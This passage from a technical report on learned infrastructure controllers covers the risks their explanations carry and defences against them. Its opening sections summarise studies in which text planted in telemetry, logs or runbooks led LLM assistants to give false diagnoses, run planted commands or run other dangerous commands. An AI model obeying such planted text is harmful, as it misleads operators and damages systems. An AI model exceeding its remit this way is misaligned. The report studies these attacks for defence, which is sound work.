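The assistants also made the false explanations more convincing. In one trial, the planted text blamed the errors on a web server that didn't support current encryption. The assistant looked up the server's exact version, which the attacker hadn't supplied, and added it to the diagnosis. An operator who checked the version would have found it correct and might have trusted the rest of the diagnosis.

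The 90% figure probably overstates the danger to a well-run site. The applications had no real fault, so apart from the attacker's text, the only signs of trouble the assistant saw came from the attacker's own traffic. The figure also counts the assistant's proposals, and a human operator might reject some of them. When the team removed outsiders' text from the telemetry before the assistant read it, all the repeated attacks failed.

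This attacker needs much less access than those in earlier work on learned controllers. Pasquini and colleagues cite two studies in which attackers influenced reinforcement-learning agents that defend networks by altering their telemetry. In both studies, the attacker had already broken into part of the system.

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured the effect on explanations more directly by testing summaries of security logs. For each test, they planted text in 120 synthetic attack records and gave them to GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model. Text that imitated the end of a log and a finished analysis made 96% of the summaries misleading when the system had no defences, and still 38% when the assistant had to use fixed wordings. Text that looked like encoded data made none of them misleading, so the model could evidently describe the attacks correctly when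 the planted text had no effect.

Most of the misled summaries left out the attack, played it down or concluded that no action was necessary. According to the paper, none of them explicitly labelled the record benign, so a filter for that label would catch almost nothing. However, the one example the paper prints does call the record benign, which is hard to reconcile with that count. When the assistant only had to label each record, the most effective text was written as if it came from the security team, and it led the assistant to label 68% of the attacks benign.

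Models vary widely in how often they run commands planted in logs. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) planted commands in cloud logs and gave the logs to eight models acting as debugging assistants. When the models were free to make repairs, they ran the planted command word for word in 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 86.2% (Llama 3.3 70B) of trials. When Shah told them only to investigate and report, seven of the eight ran it in less than 2% of trials, but Llama ran it in 30%.

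These figures measure actions, and an assistant that runs nothing may still repeat a false diagnosis in its report. One model, Devstral 2, ran a planted command, and its stated reason was that the logs documented the solution. A model that doesn't run the planted command can still run other dangerous ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected the attack in 72% of trials, but in 19% it ran other dangerous commands of its own, compared with none in 50 trials with harmless logs.

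In *TriFleetRCA* (2026), a smaller model resisted malicious text planted in a runbook, a document with instructions for handling incidents. The text was an obvious attack that told the model to ignore its instructions and delete part of the system, and the paper warns that the result is weak evidence of resistance to subtler attacks. Pasquini and colleagues' results suggest that this warning is justified. Some defences even give attackers another place to plant text. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that intruders can leave text in a decoy, a fake resource meant to attract them, and expect defenders to read it.

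### Could the attacker do worse directly?

Someone who can falsify an explanation may also be able to cause harm without doing so. An insider who can delete customers' data gains little from altering a chart first, and a supplier who wants a single sudden outage can build it into the controller. However, the outsider in Pasquini and colleagues' tests could change the servers only through a false diagnosis.

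False explanations also matter when the harm continues until someone finds the cause. If sabotage costs $c$ per hour, and the operator finds it after $T_0$ hours with an accurate explanation and $T_1$ hours with a false one, the falsification adds

$$c\,(T_1-T_0)$$

to the damage. Suppose a planted rule wastes 500 dollars' worth of capacity an hour. If the operator finds it in four hours with an accurate explanation and in three days with a false one, the loss rises from 2,000 dollars to 36,000.

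The delay matters less if the operator can limit the damage without a diagnosis, for instance by returning to a simple rule as soon as performance drops. Quiet sabotage is more dangerous because overall performance may hardly change. If a scheduler gives one customer slightly more than its share, an accurate explanation might be the operator's best chance of noticing.

Finding the cause of a fault is difficult even without an attacker. *SREGym* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents that operate live systems, reports that the agents correctly diagnosed between 38.1% and 72.6% of faults, depending on the agent and model. The rate fell for every combination when the test included unrelated disturbances. In several cases the agent found evidence of the real cause but disregarded it because it was pursuing one of the disturbances. A planted false cause could have the same effect. Repairs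 suffered less than diagnoses because the agents often checked their work and recovered from wrong guesses. None of these studies measures how much longer human operators take to find a fault when someone has falsified the explanation.

An attacker can also falsify the explanation of a correct decision to alarm the operator, who then does the damage. A tenant can't switch off a scheduler, but an operator who believes it favours certain customers might, and every tenant would then have to use whatever replaced it. If the operator investigates and finds nothing wrong, the attacker can try again, and after several false alarms the operator may start to ignore real alarms.

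## Who should see which explanation, and which protections work?

An operator can reduce the risks of explanations by controlling who sees them, or by fixing the weaknesses they reveal so that disclosure does less harm. How much effort each deserves depends partly on an old dispute about secrecy.

### Is it safer to keep the rules secret?

In cryptography, Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. By the same argument, if tenants can jump the queue by reading a scheduler's rule, the rule is bad and the operator should change it. Secrecy leaves the flaw in place and hides it from people who might report it. An operator who watches average waiting times may never notice that the scheduler neglects one tenant's jobs, but that tenant has good reason to check.

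The case for secrecy is that a learned policy has nothing like a cryptographic key, which can be replaced in a second without changing the rest of the system. If a policy leaks, its operator has to train another, test it and introduce it in stages. Training alone took 22 hours for DeepRM, a small scheduler in a simulator. A new policy trained with the same reward may also have the same weakness. And because the policy was learned rather than written by a person, nobody can be sure before publishing it that it contains nothing worth exploiting.

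Tenants are a good test of both arguments because they can submit test jobs regardless of what the operator publishes. In the earlier fast-queue example, 12 test jobs revealed both thresholds, so secrecy protected very little. When the answers were very unreliable, the tenant needed about 2,000 test jobs, and the operator would probably have retrained the policy before the tenant finished.

*Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) describes a search for conditions in which learned controllers perform badly. The search uses neither explanations nor the controllers' internals. For a congestion controller, it found losses of 64% of the achievable performance, but trying random conditions was enough to find losses of about 40%. For a load balancer, which distributes jobs among servers, it found losses of 43.5%, while the best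 older search method found only about 7%. Keeping the load balancer's weakness secret might therefore have worked against an attacker with the older tools, but not against one with the new tool, whose code is public. However, these searches need a controller that the attacker can run offline, which a tenant usually doesn't have.

Keeping a policy secret mostly delays attackers. The delay is longest when the policy is complicated and changes often, and very short when it is simple and stable. An operator can get the benefits of openness without publishing the policy in full, by giving auditors the whole policy and giving neglected tenants a way to complain. But auditing only works if the auditors are competent and independent, since nobody else can check their conclusions.

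### What each audience needs

The table lists the least revealing explanation that would probably serve each audience. These choices are judgements based on the disclosures described earlier, not experimental results.

| Audience | What they need to know | Least revealing explanation that serves them | What they can do without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | Why the controller acted, and whether to overrule it | Explanations of single decisions next to the telemetry, plus a list of known weaknesses | Tenants' names, except when investigating a complaint |
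| Auditors | Whether the controller is safe and treats tenants as promised | Supervised access to the policy and to records without names, so that they can run their own tests | Live telemetry, and copies to take away |
| Tenants | Why their job is waiting, what they can change and how to complain | A reason that concerns their own job, a rough waiting time and one or two coarse suggestions | Exact thresholds, and other tenants' jobs |
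| The public | Whether a learned controller is in use, what it aims for and who answers for it | A general description, with performance and incidents summarised over long periods | The policy, a surrogate or current load |

Operators need the most detail because they have to act on it. Auditors need access to the policy more than explanations of it, because a supplier can falsify an explanation. With access, auditors can change the customer's name on a test job and see whether its place in the queue changes, rather than rely on an attribution that gives the name a score of zero.

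Tenants are the hardest group to serve. The operator could replace the earlier message, "Your job is waiting because another user holds 48 of the 64 accelerators", with "Your job needs more accelerators than are free. It will probably start in two to four hours. Jobs that need 8 or fewer usually start within an hour." The operator can base the last sentence on the previous month's records, so it doesn't reveal today's load. The first sentence reveals that fewer accelerators are free than the tenant requested, but the tenant already knows that because the job is waiting.

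Advice about the tenant's own request, such as X-Sched's suggestions for meeting a deadline, also fits this approach. Rounding the numbers in such advice helps hide exact limits. If the real limit for quick service is 11 accelerators, advising "8 or fewer" is still useful to honest tenants, though some of them will request fewer than they could have had.

### Limiting what explanations disclose

Access control is the easiest protection to apply to explanations that only operators need. Oksuz and colleagues recommend treating stored explanations as sensitive data, with logins, minimal permissions, encryption, deletion after a set time and a record of who has read them. They classify these measures as proposals that researchers have not yet evaluated against attacks on explanations. The measures would stop someone from reading reports about another tenant's jobs, but they would not stop an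 attacker from deriving explanations from the controller's outputs. They also cannot protect a surrogate model that has already been published.

Delaying the release of an explanation protects information that goes out of date. A cluster's load changes by the hour, so last week's figures are of little use to someone planning an attack today. But a policy's thresholds stay the same until the operator retrains it, so releasing them a week late gives almost no protection.

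Aggregation can hide single jobs. If a competitor uses 48 accelerators for seven hours, the weekly average rises by only $48\times 7/168=2$ accelerators, which a reader could easily mistake for ordinary variation. But the operator has to publish separate weeks. If it updates a rolling weekly average every hour, the change between two updates is

$$\frac{u_{\text{new}}-u_{\text{old}}}{168}$$

where $u_{\text{new}}$ is the use in the newest hour and $u_{\text{old}}$ is the use in the hour that has just dropped out. A reader who knows the older figure can calculate the newer one exactly. Aggregation also fails on a cluster with only two tenants, since each can subtract its own use from the total.

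Query limits work less well the more each answer reveals. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack by Khouna and colleagues that makes exact copies of decision trees and random forests from counterfactual explanations, often with far fewer queries than an older attack. X-Sched bases its advice on a random forest, but the attack requires the closest possible counterfactuals, and X-Sched's suggestions aren't necessarily the closest. An attacker who needs few queries looks like an ordinary user and can spread them over several accounts. Limiting explanations also doesn't stop tenants from submitting test jobs, and a strict limit on jobs would hurt honest tenants.

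Added noise has the best measurements, though all come from classifiers. Some of the methods below use differential privacy, which adds enough randomness that the output hardly depends on any single record.

| Protection | Attack tested | Measured effect | Cost or remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping, masking and noise in attributions | Membership inference | Leakage fell by 46.5% to 95% | Average loss of usefulness of at most 3.3% |
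| Small changes to attributions, made with a variant of the fast gradient sign method | Copying the model | The copy's accuracy changed by 0.49 to 0.65 percentage points | Almost no protection |
| Differentially private counterfactuals | Copying the model | Copies were not much better than without counterfactuals | Some loss of useful advice |
| Noise in the model's confidence scores only | Membership inference | Attacks that used explanations still scored 0.872 to 0.885, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect | The explanations stayed unprotected |
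| Differentially private training | Membership inference | Attacks became less successful | Accuracy and explanations can suffer badly |

Noise evidently works only if it affects the numbers that the attack uses. Visibly changing an explanation is not enough, and protecting the predictions does not protect the explanations released with them. Differentially private training is the only method in the table with a formal guarantee for the training records. For a scheduler, it would protect the jobs in the training traces but not the current load or the policy.

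Noise is also weaker against someone who can ask repeatedly. If each answer has independent noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average of $n$ answers has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt n$. If $\sigma$ is 8 accelerators, a tenant who asks 16 times while the load stays the same can reduce the standard deviation to 2 by averaging the answers. The operator can prevent this by repeating the same noisy answer for the whole period.

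### Removing the reason to cheat

The measures so far limit what an attacker learns. An operator can instead change the allocation rule so that tenants gain nothing by cheating, and then publish the rule without helping anyone cheat. In the fast-queue example, the operator could also limit each tenant to a total of 100 core-minutes an hour in that queue. A tenant could still split a large job and send the pieces there, but no way of splitting it would get the tenant more than 100 core-minutes an hour.

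A max-min rule similarly prevents tenants from gaining by exaggerating their needs. It gives all tenants what they request up to an equal share, then divides the rest among those who want more. If three tenants share 100 cores and request 20, 50 and 60, they receive 20, 40 and 40. The second tenant would still get 40 cores if it claimed to need 90.

This protection works only if the operator knows which accounts belong to the same tenant. Otherwise, the second tenant could open another account, request 25 cores from each, and receive all 50, which would reduce the third tenant's share from 40 to 30. The rule also can't stop a tenant who wants to do harm. If the first tenant requests 50 cores but needs only 20, all three receive about 33, and the other two lose almost 7 each. Charging for reserved cores would make this expensive but wouldn't prevent it.

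A learned controller can still order the jobs within each tenant's share, but it can't take cores from one tenant to speed up another's short jobs, so the average waiting time may rise. Retraining the controller isn't certain to enforce these shares as reliably as a fixed rule outside the network can.

Robust training tries to remove the weakness from the policy itself by exposing the controller to attacks or difficult conditions. Zhang's thesis found that this can weaken an attack on a cluster scheduler. However, a change meant for rare conditions can also affect ordinary ones, because the same network weights handle both. In tests by Hè and colleagues, retraining on difficult conditions increased the performance gap under normal conditions by up to 24.3% for a video controller and 81.1% for the load balancer. For the congestion controller, the gap grew as much as fifteenfold, though from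 under 2%.

### Finding the worst cases and repairing them

Hè and colleagues built ReGuard, a tool that looks for a controller's worst failures and corrects them without retraining the controller. They tested it on Pensieve, the video controller; Sage, a congestion controller; and a load balancer from Park, a collection of simulated computer systems. Of the three, the load balancer is the most similar to a cluster scheduler.

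A search for the lowest possible reward would mostly find broken networks, in which no controller could do well. ReGuard instead searches for high regret, the difference between what a controller achieves and what it could have achieved under the same conditions:

$$R(e)=J(\pi_e^*;e)-J(\pi;e)$$

$e$ is a sequence of conditions, such as changing network speeds or arriving jobs, and $J$ is the expected total reward. $\pi$ is the learned controller, and $\pi_e^*$ is the best available alternative for those conditions. For example, if the best available reward on a failing network is 5 and the controller gets 4, the regret is 1. If a good network allows 90 and the controller gets only 30, the regret is 60, and the controller has clearly made avoidable mistakes.

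ReGuard trains a separate reinforcement-learning program to maximize regret by choosing the conditions one step at a time. Nobody can calculate the perfect alternative for each sequence, so ReGuard uses the best of several conventional methods in its place. For Sage, these are three established congestion controllers, including BBR. The operator can exclude unrealistic conditions, for instance by capping packet loss or the job arrival rate.

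The team proved that the regret of the sequence found, $\tilde e$, satisfies

$$R(\tilde e)\ge \max_{e}R(e)-\varepsilon-\delta(e^*)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the amount by which the search falls short of the best possible search and $\delta(e^*)$ is the error from using conventional methods in place of the perfect alternative in the true worst case, $e^*$. In practice neither error is known, so an operator can't use the formula to calculate how bad the worst case is. The operator does know that it is at least as bad as the failure found.

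In one case, a fast connection occasionally lost packets. BBR kept using nearly all the capacity, while Sage reacted so strongly to the losses that its throughput was 94% lower. When a few large jobs came before many small ones, the load balancer sent 97.3% of the small jobs to slow servers while fast ones were idle. A conventional rule that picks the server with the earliest expected completion sent 81.1% of them to fast servers.

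These conditions matter for security because ReGuard found the load balancer's failures by choosing only the arrival times and sizes of jobs, which tenants also choose. But ReGuard controlled every job, so the experiment doesn't show how much damage one tenant could do.

To repair a failure, ReGuard compares the controller's decisions with those of the conventional method that did better. It marks the states in which the controller was too aggressive or too cautious, then learns short rules that recognise them. One rule for the load balancer marks a state as risky when a small job arrives, slow server 1 has extra work waiting, and fast server 9 would still have little work after taking the job. Other rules then make fast servers available again. For Sage, a rule raises or lowers the sending rate by a fixed step. If no rule applies, the controller acts as usual.

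ReGuard then searches for the worst failures of the protected controller and learns a new set of rules from all the failures found so far. The table gives the average performance gap to the conventional methods. Pensieve's gap is on a logarithmic scale, so its numbers can't be compared with the percentages.

| | Pensieve | Sage | Load balancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap under normal conditions | 1.09 | 1.7% | 0.3% |
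| Gap in the failures found | 4.84 | 63.8% | 43.5% |
| Share of the gap removed by the first set of rules | 85.0% | 80.0% | 79.1% |
| Gap in the failures found after three rounds | 1.24 | 3.8% | 2.4% |

The paper gives a starting gap of 33.5%, not 43.5%, for the load balancer's three rounds, but the improvement is large either way. The first set of rules also reduced the gap under normal conditions by 18.7% to 36.1%. The rules helped in failures that other search methods found too, which suggests that they weren't merely fitted to ReGuard's examples. Sage has to make a decision every 10 milliseconds, and the rules added less than one millisecond.

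ReGuard makes slow replacement of an exposed policy less of a problem, because operators can add a rule and keep the policy. But the rules are readable and show where the original controller fails, so anyone who obtains them could use them against another operator who runs the same controller without protection.

The results don't establish security against a determined attacker. ReGuard's last search found only small gaps, but a different search might find larger ones. The rules also rely on accurate telemetry, so someone who can falsify it could stop a rule from applying or trigger it at the wrong time. The tests measured total performance, and the team left fairness among senders to future work, so ReGuard could miss an attack that speeds up one tenant's jobs by slowing down another's.

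### Shields that explain what they block

ReGuard corrects failures that a search has found. A shield instead checks every action against a model of the system and blocks those that carry too much risk, leaving the learned controller to choose among the rest. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to explain these blocks.

The shield needs a definition of failure and a model that gives the probability of each possible next state. The risk of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

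$$\text{risk}(s,a,h)=\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,\text{risk}(s',h-1)$$

where $P(s,a,s')$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$, and $\text{risk}(s',h-1)$ is the chance of a failure within the remaining $h-1$ steps if the controller takes the safest actions from then on.

In a made-up example for an autoscaler, removing a server leads to an overloaded state with probability 0.2 and to a comfortable one with probability 0.8. The risk of a later outage is 0.5 from the overloaded state and 0.01 from the comfortable one, so the total risk of removing the server is $0.2\times0.5+0.8\times0.01=0.108$. If the operator accepts a risk of at most 0.075, the shield blocks the removal. If keeping the server lowers the probability of overload to 0.05, the risk is 0.0345, and the shield allows it.

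A state is "safe" if every action meets the limit, "critical" if only some do, and "dangerous" if none does. It is "unsafe" if the failure has already happened. In a dangerous state, the shield allows only the action with the lowest risk.

The explanation has three levels, which Rieder and colleagues illustrate with a car approaching an obstacle. A first decision tree classifies the situation as critical because the obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away. A second shows that only braking is safe below 5 metres. If the operator asks why the car can't keep its speed, a third tree shows that the car would probably move two metres closer, after which even braking couldn't prevent a collision.

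The team tested the method on an icy grid with holes, motorway driving and steering an aircraft on the ground. The largest motorway shield was a table with 232,216 entries. A single decision tree for it had 555 nodes, while the first-level tree had 57 and the second-level trees averaged about 45. Dividing the tree into levels doesn't always help. In the simplest motorway test, the single tree had only 7 nodes, as many as the first-level tree alone.

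Rieder and colleagues used tree size to measure how understandable the explanations are, and left a user study to future work. None of the tasks involved computing infrastructure. In the grid tests, building a tree took about two seconds, which would be fast enough for an autoscaler that acts every 15 seconds but not for Sage. Building the model would probably be harder, because a cluster has far more possible states than a small grid. A shield can use a simplified model, but it has to include everything that could cause the failure.

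A hostile tenant can also make the calculated risk wrong. If the model takes its probabilities from past traffic, it may give a sudden burst a one-in-a-thousand probability, although an attacker can cause one every hour. A shield with a risk limit of zero avoids this problem as long as the model includes the burst as a possibility, because it allows only actions from which the controller can always avoid failure. The motorway shield used this limit, but for an autoscaler it could mean paying for many idle servers.

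The first two trees reveal the exact boundaries of what the shield forbids, not what the controller prefers. Knowing these boundaries doesn't help an attacker get past a correct shield, but it could help them push the system close to a boundary, so that the shield has to block useful actions.

### Falling back to a simple rule

A simpler protection is to hand control to a conventional rule when performance drops or the telemetry looks wrong. If this happens automatically, a false explanation can't delay it. In the packet-loss case, switching from Sage to BBR would have restored most of the lost throughput.

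While the fallback runs, the operator loses the learned controller's advantage. If the controller normally saves 10% of server costs and the fallback runs 2% of the time, the operator gives up about 0.2 percentage points of savings. The fallback can also be the worse choice in some conditions. ReGuard compares controllers with several conventional methods because none of them is best everywhere.

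Attackers may try to trigger the fallback, especially if they know how to exploit the conventional rule. They could also make the system switch repeatedly between the learned controller and the conventional rule. A minimum time before returning to the learned controller prevents rapid switching, but it also makes each fallback last longer. The operator should therefore test the conventional rule against the same attacks and keep the exact trigger values from tenants, who don't need them.

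### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, and most learned resource managers will probably not be among them. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system in critical digital infrastructure is high-risk only if it meets three conditions. It must serve as a safety component, its use must concern the management and operation of that infrastructure, and the organisation using it must be an officially designated critical entity. (Separate rules apply to AI built into certain regulated products.)

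*Recital 55* of the Act describes safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity or people's health and safety. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives the example of a system that controls fire alarms in cloud computing centres. The page places systems that optimise a network or predict its load outside the high-risk category, so a scheduler or autoscaler that only improves speed and cost would also fall outside it. A learned controller that prevents dangerous overheating in a data centre might qualify as a safety component, because it would protect the building and the people in it.

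Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisation using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The supplier must also provide instructions covering the system's accuracy, known risks and human oversight measures. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including measures against manipulated training data, adversarial inputs and attacks on confidentiality. The two articles are compatible because Article 13 requires information for the organisation using the system, but does not require the policy to be published or shared with tenants.

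Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, but it excludes the Act's critical-infrastructure category, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. Tenants would therefore not have this right even if the controller were classed as high-risk in that category. AlgoSoc points out that EU data protection law can provide a separate right to an explanation. That right belongs to individuals, not companies, and concerns automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, so a delayed computing job would rarely qualify. For most tenants, the contract with the operator will matter more.

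An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems in critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). According to McCann FitzGerald, systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An operator who retrains a high-risk controller after December 2027 would have to consider whether the new policy counts as a significant change.
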